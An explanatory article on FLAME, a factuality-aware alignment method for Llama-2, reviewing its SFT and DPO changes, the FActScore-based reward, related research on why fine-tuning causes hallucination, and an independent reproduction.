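# FLAME: factuality-aware alignment for large language models

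## Why might training a model to be helpful make it state more false facts?

FLAME, short for factuality-aware alignment, is a method for training large language models to follow instructions without making them state more false facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta AI introduced it in *FLAME* (2024). They use "alignment" narrowly to mean the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. They claim that the usual version of this training fails to improve a model's factual accuracy and often makes it hallucinate more, that is, present more false statements as fact. They trace the problem to the training data, so FLAME replaces part of that data and keeps the standard training algorithms.

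Training a model to imitate example answers may not make it more accurate, even though human writers compose those answers with some care.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network that is first trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It learns most of its factual knowledge during this stage, called pre-training. The pre-trained model is a poor assistant, though, because a likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Developers can get it to answer by putting a few worked examples before the request, which is called few-shot prompting.

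Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a lasting habit of answering instructions by training it to imitate example responses collected by developers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of responses to the same instruction, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

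FLAME uses a simpler substitute for that last stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes preference pairs, each made up of an instruction $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimizes this loss:

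$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The gain $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the reference model. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.

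The DPO formula uses only a mark showing which response in each pair is better, with no separate measure of truth, so DPO trains the model to produce whatever kind of response is marked as better. The loss depends on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the worse one falls faster.

### Counting false facts

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so judging the whole answer right or wrong gives little information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each response into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and checks them against a reference source such as Wikipedia. A response's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over its responses.

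Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes. This sentence contains three atomic facts: her birthplace, her birth year and the number of prizes. Wikipedia supports the first two but not the third (Curie won two), so the response scores 66.7%. If the model's next biography has ten atomic facts and Wikipedia supports only one, that response scores 10%, and the FActScore over both is their average, 38.3%.

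The score measures precision and doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that writes two safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full page. The average also excludes refusals to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

They also found that accuracy in the biographies they checked falls steeply for lesser-known people (from 80% to 16% for the ChatGPT of early 2023) and declines towards the end of a response. They suggest that accuracy declines within a response because the early sentences contain commonly repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

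### The two suspected causes

Lin and colleagues suspect that each stage of alignment makes the model state more false facts for a different reason. During SFT, the human responses may contain facts that the model did not reliably learn in pre-training. For example, a human writer who looks up the history of coffee will include dates and names that the model has no basis for producing. Training the model to produce them anyway might teach it to state specifics whether or not it has learned them.

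In the preference stage, the reward may be the cause. Judges of helpfulness, human or automated, tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers, and a single score for overall quality gives too little weight to factual accuracy. A model trained on such scores writes more, and the added material is likely to be its least reliable, since Min and colleagues found that later sentences contain more errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation, that fluency and confidence are rewarded at the expense of correctness.

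### The biography experiment

Before building FLAME, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot study on writing short biographies. They chose this task because accuracy is nearly all that matters for it and most of the facts can be checked against Wikipedia. The model was Llama-2 7B, a pre-trained model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They used 500 people for training and the 183 people from the FActScore work for testing, with both groups drawn evenly across nationalities, professions and degrees of fame.

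To get training biographies more accurate than those Llama-2 7B wrote from memory, FLAME used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved documents to draw on while it writes. Of the 500 people, five served as few-shot examples, with biographies written by the larger Llama-2-Chat 70B. For each of the other 495, the same Llama-2 7B wrote ten biographies using ten Wikipedia passages and, for comparison, ten from memory, making 4,950 of each kind.

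Each SFT run trained the model to imitate either the from-memory biographies or the retrieval-backed ones. One DPO run used pairs drawn from the model's ten from-memory biographies of each person, which gave 45 possible pairs per person. The biography with the higher FActScore was marked as better, and ties were dropped. The other DPO run paired a retrieval-backed biography with a from-memory one and marked the retrieval-backed one as better.

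| Model | Training text | FActScore | Correct / false facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | none | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieval | none | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT | its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | retrieval-backed preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

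Retrieval made the text much more accurate, scoring 55.4 against 39.1. But when both models wrote without retrieval, the one trained on the retrieval-backed text was less accurate than the one trained on its own text. The difference was far larger in DPO. Training the model on rankings of its own attempts raised its score from 37.9 after SFT to 41.6, while training it to prefer retrieval-backed text lowered the score to 23.5, with about 35 false facts in the average biography. Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved text contained information the model didn't know, and that training on it encouraged the model to produce unfamiliar information. Their remedy is to train a model on text it produced itself.

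### Unknown facts or unlikely text?

The results are better evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. The two SFT training sets led to scores 2.2 points apart, but each model has only one score, based on 183 people whose biographies range from easy to nearly impossible, so another sample could widen or close the gap. SFT on the model's own text also scored 1.2 points below the pre-trained model, so some of the loss occurs without new knowledge.

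More importantly, the paper does not measure which facts Llama-2 7B already knew. Retrieval-backed biographies surely contain more unfamiliar facts than the model's own, but they also borrow Wikipedia's phrasing, and they may choose different details and order them differently. A cleaner test would hold the style fixed and vary only the share of unknown facts.

The drop to 23.5 is too large to be due to chance, but it has a second possible explanation. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs in which both responses come from the reference model. Here, every better response came from one source and every worse response from another, so the model could lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between the sources, in wording or content. It could not do this when both biographies in a pair were its own.

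Other work shows that DPO can fail when it trains on responses from outside the model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), a study of models that describe images, argues that a model can never learn a preferred response through DPO if that response has near-zero probability under the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* describes a "squeezing effect", in which running DPO too long on responses from outside the model makes even the desired ones less likely.

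The fact counts may reflect this mismatch. After DPO towards retrieval-backed text, the model stated 47.6 facts per biography. On the same test people, the pre-trained model averaged 36.4 from memory and 34.5 with retrieval. The trained model therefore stated many more facts than either source, including the text it had supposedly learned to prefer. However, Lin and colleagues compare this model with the one that had gone through SFT on retrieval-backed text. If DPO started from that model, the preferred biographies were less unfamiliar to it, which would weaken the mismatch explanation. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this preparation when the pairs come from elsewhere. The pilot does not show how much of the drop came from unknown facts and how much from the mismatch.

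### What fine-tuning on new facts does

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on unfamiliar knowledge in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, because they measured which facts the model didn't know. They used closed-book questions, which are short factual questions that a model must answer without documents. They put each question to Google's pre-trained PaLM 2-S many times, with ten different sets of few-shot examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on separate questions.

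The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it finally learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of training examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. For a training set of half known and half unknown examples, the formula gives about 40.5% when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% when it has learned both halves. Either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided nearly all the harm.

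This is a controlled demonstration of the effect that Lin and colleagues suspect, though it uses one-line answers rather than biographies. Training length also complicates the comparison. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results after five to ten passes through the data and their worst after fifty, while the SFT baseline in the main FLAME experiments was trained for only about three. They also left DPO for future work, so their result is not direct evidence about the largest drop in the pilot.

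Why should learning one fact damage another? Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts that they had kept out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model took in new facts. With only known facts in the training set, it stayed level. They then compared three explanations:

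- Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer regardless of what it has learned, which is close to the habit that Lin and colleagues worry about.
- The model runs short of room, and new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Learning a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning coded places never lowered it by more than 4, even at a million. This difference counts against a habit of answering or a lack of capacity as the cause, since either should make both kinds of places do similar harm. With ten thousand facts, the researchers also tried names in between,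 and the loss grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject, $k$, to an output direction for each answer, $u$. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ shifts the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

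where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the model represents the two alike. A random code overlaps with almost nothing, so the same lesson does little damage elsewhere.

On this account, training on biographies is risky because the people in one set resemble those in another. The small drop after SFT in the FLAME pilot is in the expected direction. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, so the problem is damage to what the model knew, rather than a learned tendency to make things up. This explanation also suggests other remedies. They cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points by penalizing the model for moving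 away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned the new facts.

The effect is smaller with realistic data. After the smallest Qwen model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, its accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

Forgetting cannot explain every false statement, because models also make things up about subjects they never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this case with Llama-2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model cannot easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar training examples, so it learns a blind guess at what such answers tend to look like, and falls back on that guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

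They tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, while in another, the unfamiliar questions always had B or C as the answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the second model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C, but it still answered familiar questions properly. With open trivia questions, they relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the frequency of that reply no longer depended on familiarity.

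This is closer to the habit that Lin and colleagues describe, and it does not conflict with the interference results, which concern facts the model had previously learned. It also suggests that the problem depends more on how the training data answer unfamiliar questions than on whether they include them. Training on confident, specific answers to these questions teaches the model to guess confidently and specifically, while training on "I don't know" does not.

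### Rewards for guessing

The biography pilot did not test the other suspected cause, a reward for long and detailed answers, because its pairs never rewarded helpfulness. Kang and colleagues varied the reward in reinforcement learning on the same kinds of question. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, picking at random among four options scored higher on average (−1.75), and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model learned to abstain.

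They found that reward models can also be wrong about unfamiliar material. For biographies, they trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5 and another on text from Llama-2 7B, the model they meant to improve. The one trained on GPT-3.5 text greatly overrated responses about obscure subjects. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, 53% of the facts in the generated biographies were true, compared with 64% with the other reward model and 47% after SFT alone.

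Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the point about incentives to the whole field. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who train towards such scores will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the incentives rather than measuring it, and they add that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of error, including common misconceptions. The literature review in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also describes the effect of reinforcement learning from feedback on hallucination as debated.

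Recent measurements show assistants doing worse than the pre-trained models they were built from, at least on short questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five such pairs on about 22,000 factual questions. The assistants' accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower, and wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of 95% or more were 10 to 35 times as common.

Some of that gap comes from the chat formatting that normally surrounds a question to an assistant. Huang and colleagues removed this formatting in a further test on three pairs. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, whose pre-trained version made 63, and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B, whose pre-trained version made 18. The researchers attribute most of the increase over the pre-trained versions to changes in the models' weights. By these counts, weight changes account for just over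 half of the increase in Mistral-7B, but formatting accounts for most of it in Llama-3-8B.

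## How does FLAME change the two training stages?

FLAME changes the training data only for instructions that call for factual knowledge. For those instructions, SFT trains the model on its own answers instead of human ones, and DPO uses extra preference pairs ranked by accuracy. Everything else follows a standard recipe, which Lin and colleagues also use alone as their baseline.

### The standard recipe

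The baseline starts from the pre-trained Llama-2 70B and follows the recipe in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a single model both writes responses and grades them. Lin and colleagues chose this recipe because it is simple and needs neither human raters nor a stronger model such as GPT-4 to grade the responses.

The SFT data consist of 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public dataset of crowd-sourced conversations. Each instruction is the opening turn of an English conversation, paired with the human response that raters ranked highest. Another 1,630 examples teach the model to grade a response to an instruction by writing a short justification and a score out of 5. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, adding such examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings of response pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%.

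The grading prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for factual accuracy. One training example gives 5 out of 5 to an account of Edward Snowden's leaks that says he was a contractor for the National Security Agency in 2006, the year he joined the CIA. The justification for the score covers structure and completeness but doesn't address whether the dates are correct.

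For the preference stage, Llama-2-Chat 70B wrote about 20,000 new instructions. The SFT model wrote four responses to each and graded every response three times, and the three grades were averaged into an instruction-following score. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair unless they tied, which left 18,454 pairs for DPO. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, one round of this procedure made the average response 42% longer, which fits the suspicion that such a reward favours longer responses.

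### Factuality-aware SFT

FLAME's first step is to identify the instructions that require factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues use the SFT model from the standard recipe for this, so they have to train that model before FLAME's own training can begin. They prompt it with each instruction and the question "do you need the factual knowledge from Wikipedia?", and it outputs yes or no. It classified 1,013 of the 3,200 seed instructions as fact-based.

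"Please give me a brief history of coffee" is fact-based, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" is not. In less clear cases, the classifier counted a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-based, but not a question about whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems. Lin and colleagues publish examples like these but don't report the classifier's accuracy.

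FLAME then gets answers from the pre-trained model by few-shot prompting. For each fact-based instruction, a retrieval model called DRAGON+ finds the five most similar instructions in the seed data. These go into the prompt along with their human responses, and the pre-trained model writes ten responses, with some randomness so that they differ.

In the paper's illustration, the examples for the coffee instruction include an outline of the history of Turkey and a brief history of Duke University's basketball team. They show the model what a short history looks like without supplying any facts about coffee. One sampled response opens in prose, another is a timeline and a third is a numbered list.

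The training set now has ten self-written responses for each of the 1,013 fact-based instructions, one human response for each of the other 2,187, and the same grading examples as before. The model trains only on its own histories of coffee. It still trains on the human story about the pig, since human responses are good examples of following instructions and a made-up story has few facts to get wrong. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-2 70B on this mixture for 500 steps of 32 examples each.

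This stage doesn't check whether the self-written responses are true. One of the illustrated samples contains the claim that coffee originated in Ethiopia in the ninth century, but that date comes from a legend about a goatherd, and firm evidence of coffee drinking begins in fifteenth-century Yemen. If Lin and colleagues' hypothesis is right, such errors do limited harm, because the danger comes from training on facts the model hasn't learned, and these are mistakes it already makes. But a self-written response about an obscure subject is often a confident guess, and experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that training on such guesses teaches a model to guess.

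Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Stick to What You Know*, and their variant of the method filters the model's own claims against Wikipedia before training. They also point out that when FLAME replaces a whole human response, it discards the facts the model knew along with those it didn't.

The loss could be large. Becker and colleagues split human responses from Open Assistant into separate claims and wrote five questions for each claim that required knowledge. They counted a claim as known if the pre-trained model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on at most two. By this fairly lenient test, 79.4% of the claims counted as known for Qwen3-4B, which is less than a tenth the size of Llama-2 70B. If the share is at least as high for the larger model, no more than about a fifth of the human writers' claims were unfamiliar to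 it.

### Factuality-aware DPO

In the preference stage, the new SFT model takes over both writing and grading. It writes four responses to each of the generated instructions and scores them for instruction following exactly as in the standard recipe, which produces 18,603 pairs. Where an instruction is fact-based, the same four responses also go through a separate factuality reward model:

1. A program splits the response into sentences, and a Llama-2 7B model fine-tuned for the task splits each sentence into atomic facts.
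2. A search with the instruction as its query finds 20 passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. Another model re-ranks them and keeps the best ten.
3. A Llama 7B model trained to follow instructions reads the ten passages with one atomic fact and answers true or false.
4. The reward is the share of the atomic facts marked true, as in FActScore.

FLAME builds each factuality pair from the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, treating the one with the highest reward as better. It discards the pair if the two responses' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5. This left 4,211 pairs.

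The coffee instruction itself comes from the seed data, while the preference stage uses the newly generated instructions, such as a request for information about Mac OS. Suppose, though, that the generated set had contained the coffee instruction as well, and that the four responses had received these invented scores:

| Response | Instruction-following score | Facts marked true | Factuality reward |
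|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and detailed | 4.33 | 18 of 30 | 0.60 |
| B: medium length | 4.00 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| C: short | 3.67 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| D: disorganized | 3.00 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |

The instruction-following pair ranks A above D. Standard alignment would use only this pair, so the model would learn to write more like A, the response with the most false facts. FLAME adds a factuality pair that ranks B above A. It keeps this pair because the two responses' instruction-following scores differ by only 0.33.

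If A had scored 4.67, the gap between A and B would have been 0.67 and FLAME would have dropped the factuality pair. It does not pick a replacement from the other responses, so the only remaining preference pair would have been A over D.

Lin and colleagues do not explain the limit of 0.5, but it keeps the two responses in a pair about equally helpful, so the pair mainly trains the model to be accurate. It also keeps very short, safe responses from being chosen as the better response, since the judge would probably give them a much lower score and the limit would then remove the pair. However, the limit also removes pairs where the judge scores the less accurate response much higher, which are the cases where standard alignment most encourages false statements.

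The pig story, or the similar generated instruction about a dog that goes to Mars, contributes only an instruction-following pair. If such a story were checked against Wikipedia, nearly every sentence would be marked false, and training on those results might teach the model to write duller stories.

### The training run

DPO starts from the factuality-aware SFT model, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, and runs for 500 steps with 64 pairs per step. Lin and colleagues write that they sample uniformly between the two sets of pairs. If this means half from each set, the model sees each factuality pair about 3.8 times on average and each instruction-following pair less than once, so the factuality pairs carry far more weight than their share of the data. We can't check this in the code because Lin and colleagues did not release it, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and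 colleagues, 2026) notes in trying to reproduce FLAME and four other methods.

SFT took about one hour and DPO about four on 64 Nvidia A100 processors, for a total of roughly 320 processor-hours. This excludes the work of making the data. A 70-billion-parameter model graded four responses to each of 20,000 instructions three times, for a total of 240,000 gradings, not counting any fact-checking.

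The factuality pairs use a separate reward, so a response can't make up for its errors there by being helpful. Every response in the preference pairs comes from the model that DPO then trains, which avoids the mismatch of sources in the pilot study. But as Amatya and colleagues observe, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they may become less representative of its current writing as training goes on.

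### How good is the factuality reward?

DPO trains on the ranking in each factuality pair without checking it, so the second stage depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Lin and colleagues tested the reward model on responses in which human annotators had marked the false statements. The annotations come from Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), whose *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* also introduces a model that finds and corrects such errors. Lin and colleagues ranked the responses by the number of errors the reward model found and again by the number the annotators found, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

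The result was 0.34. If no responses tie, this means that the two rankings agree on the order of 67% of all pairs of responses, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The other versions they tried did worse:

| Model that checks the facts | Unit checked | Passages | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (chosen version) | atomic fact | 10 | 0.34 |
| Llama 7B | atomic fact | 5 | 0.32 |
| Baseline SFT model, 70B | atomic fact | 10 | 0.31 |
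| Baseline SFT model, 70B | atomic fact | 5 | 0.28 |
| Llama 7B | sentence | 10 | 0.25 |
| Llama 7B | sentence | 5 | 0.20 |

Splitting sentences into atomic facts made the most difference, and a checker ten times larger brought no gain. The factuality reward's correlation is weak, as is that of the comparable instruction-following judge in Yuan and colleagues' work, which reached a $\tau$ of only 0.25 against human rankings, though on different material.

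The figure of 0.34 may still overstate how reliable the reward is in training. The test compares numbers of errors, while training uses the share of facts that are correct. Long responses tend to contain more errors, so a reward model that measured little except length would still agree with the annotators' error counts to some extent. Dividing by the number of facts removes most of this length effect. FLAME pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses, which should help because a large measured gap is more likely to be real than a small one, but it sets no minimum gap for its factuality pairs.

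Some errors are predictable because the search uses the instruction as its query, so every fact in a response is checked against the same ten passages. This works for a biography, because the person's own article covers most of what a response is likely to mention. But a history of coffee might mention Ottoman law or Brazilian exports, and a true statement about either could count as false because none of the ten passages mentions it. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that some sentences make no factual claim. A response about the Commodore 64 computer may score lower because it opens with "Of course."

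The reward can also be too high because it credits any supported claim, whether or not the claim is relevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues criticize FActScore and similar measures for this, and FLAME's reward has the same form. A true remark about tea, for example, would raise the score of a history of coffee. The only safeguard is the limit on the difference in instruction-following scores, and a single irrelevant remark would be unlikely to push the difference past that limit.

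FLAME is also limited by using Wikipedia as its only standard of truth. Its copy, from December 2021, has nothing on later events and little on many obscure subjects, and it is a poor guide to questions on which informed people disagree. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can claim only agreement with Wikipedia, and they warn that the method could reinforce Wikipedia's biases. Like the training method, their FActScore evaluator combines Wikipedia passages with a Llama-based checker, so a model could improve on the test partly by learning what this kind of checker accepts.

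## What did FLAME achieve, and was it reproduced?

In the published tests, FLAME made Llama-2 70B more accurate than standard alignment did, with no measurable loss of helpfulness. An independent team that retrained the models in 2026 found a smaller gain in accuracy and a clear loss of helpfulness.

### The tests

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with Alpaca Eval, a set of 805 instructions. Two models answer each instruction, and a judge model (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) picks the better answer. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, so 50% means the two models did equally well.

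According to AlpacaEval's documentation, this judge agrees with the majority of human annotators 68.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. The judge picks the longer answer in 65% of comparisons where the lengths clearly differ. Automatic judges may also favour style over factual accuracy, according to the same documentation.

For accuracy, Lin and colleagues used FActScore on three sets of instructions:

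- Biography asks for the lives of the 183 people from the pilot study.
- Alpaca Fact consists of the 241 Alpaca Eval instructions that FLAME's classifier judged to be fact-based.
- FAVA has 141 instructions that require knowledge, taken from several sources.

FLAME leaves out FActScore's optional penalty for responses with fewer than ten atomic facts, because Alpaca Eval was expected to catch answers with too little detail. FAVA is not a fully independent test, since annotated responses from the same collection were used to choose the factuality reward model.

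### FLAME against standard alignment

The table gives the FActScore on each set and the win rate against standard alignment. "Standard DPO" means DPO on instruction-following pairs only.

| Model | Win rate | Biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Correct / false facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, with five example biographies | – | 53.1 | – | – | 15.3 / 13.5 |
| Standard SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
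| Factuality-aware SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| Standard alignment | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, standard DPO | 50.4% | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 24.0 / 28.7 |
| Standard SFT, factuality-aware DPO | 51.7% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 33.2 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 23.4 / 43.6 |

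FLAME beats standard alignment by 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on Alpaca Fact and 6.0 on FAVA. Its average biography has 6.5 fewer false facts and 1.3 more correct ones. Both counts also changed in the same directions on the other two sets.

The win rate of 51.2% shows neither a loss nor a gain in helpfulness. Lin and colleagues give no error bars and consider win rates unsuitable for significance tests. However, the AlpacaEval leaderboard lists standard errors of about 1.7 points for models in the middle of the range, so the 1.2-point difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

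The biographies also support the suspicion that rewarding helpfulness encourages false statements. Compared with standard SFT alone, standard alignment added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones to the average biography. About 30% of the added facts were correct, compared with 44% of the facts in the SFT-only biographies.

On broader questions, the evidence is mixed. Standard DPO added 6.2 correct and 5.6 false facts to the average Alpaca Fact response, and FActScore rose by 3 points. On FAVA, it added 6.9 correct and 1.0 false facts, but FActScore fell by 1.5 points. This can happen because FActScore weights every response equally, while long responses have more influence on the average fact counts.

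Llama-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same pre-trained model, was the most helpful model in the comparison and the least accurate on biographies. Standard alignment's problem with accuracy is therefore probably not limited to the self-rewarding recipe, although Meta's proprietary training data differ in too many ways to identify a cause.

### What each stage contributes

Each of FLAME's two stages improves accuracy on its own. Factuality-aware SFT followed by standard DPO beats standard alignment by 4.0 points on biographies, 2.3 on Alpaca Fact and 2.1 on FAVA. Standard SFT followed by factuality-aware DPO gains less on biographies (2.6) but more on Alpaca Fact (3.4) and FAVA (3.5).

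Before any preference training, factuality-aware SFT removed 7.3 false facts from the average biography and only 1.2 correct ones. Lin and colleagues also tried training on the model's own responses to every instruction, including requests for stories. That version scored 48.5 on biographies and won 48.1% of comparisons with standard SFT, while the version that kept human responses where facts matter less won 51.2%. The difference in win rate could be due to chance.

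In the preference stage, leaving out the instruction-following pairs did much more harm. A model trained with standard SFT and then DPO on only factuality pairs scored 47.1 on biographies, 48.2 on Alpaca Fact and 57.9 on FAVA, but its win rate against standard alignment was just 40.8%.

### Which design choices matter?

Lin and colleagues describe the classifier that picks out fact-based instructions as key to the method. Their results suggest that it mainly protects helpfulness. Without it, SFT drew equally on human and self-written responses for every instruction, which lowered the win rate against standard SFT from 51.2% to 47.6% and the biography score from 49.5 to 48.4. In the preference stage, removing it meant ranking all kinds of responses by factual accuracy. The biography score then rose from 45.0 to 46.8, while the win rate against standard alignment fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. (These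 preference experiments all started from standard SFT.)

Adding a second classifier, meant to exempt sentences such as "Of course" from the fact check, lowered the biography score to 42.9, barely above standard alignment. Lin and colleagues suspect that the classifier was too inaccurate, and their examples support this. It classified a sentence about the Commodore 128 succeeding the Commodore 64 as needing no fact check.

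How FLAME picks its factuality pairs made little difference. Using all eligible pairs among the four responses, instead of pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 but raised the biography score only from 44.9 to 45.0. Choosing pairs by a single combined reward, five times the factuality score plus the instruction-following score, gave a biography score of 45.1 and a win rate of 50.1%. This weakens the case for keeping the two rewards separate, since a single reward worked about as well when it gave enough weight to factuality.

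### Shorter answers or vaguer ones?

Length explains only a small part of these results, even though a model can avoid false statements by writing less. Starting from standard SFT, standard DPO and factuality-aware DPO each made the average Alpaca Eval response 64% longer. On the three factual sets, factuality-aware DPO's responses were 4% to 8% shorter than standard DPO's and contained 13% to 17% fewer false facts.

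Lin and colleagues think FLAME reduces errors by making the model less detailed about subjects it probably doesn't know. Their example is Marianne McAndrew, an actress with little coverage in Wikipedia. The model trained with standard alignment names two husbands and gives the years of both marriages. FLAME's version says only that she married twice and had two children.

The example also shows how limited the change is. FLAME's biography is only slightly shorter and dates the 1969 film to 1964. It also gives an exact birthday that differs from the one in the other model's biography, so at least one of the two birthdays is wrong. Even for the well-known South Korean actor Ji Sung, whose biographies were mostly correct, both models gave the date of birth as 29 February 1977, which is impossible because 1977 was not a leap year.

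### Where the gains stop

No fine-tuned version matched the pre-trained model's 53.1 on biographies. FLAME's biographies contain an average of 28.5 false facts, more than twice the pre-trained model's 13.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLAME, because the five examples also led the pre-trained model to write much shorter biographies, and accuracy tends to decline as a biography goes on. Lin and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on knowledge tests that earlier researchers had found after alignment.

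FLAME's preference stage contributes to the shortfall. It lowered the biography score from 49.5 to 47.9 and added 9.0 false facts per biography, though it raised the scores on Alpaca Fact and FAVA. On biographies, FLAME reduces the damage from standard alignment but does not eliminate it.

The improvement also doesn't carry over to short answers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, FLAME and standard alignment tied at 30.5 on the main measure, and FLAME was slightly lower on the other two. FLAME's open-ended answers on TruthfulQA scored higher on two measures of word overlap (0.20 against 0.03, and 0.96 against 0.54). Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and from 59.3% to 58.2% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues attribute this to FLAME's focus on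 long responses.

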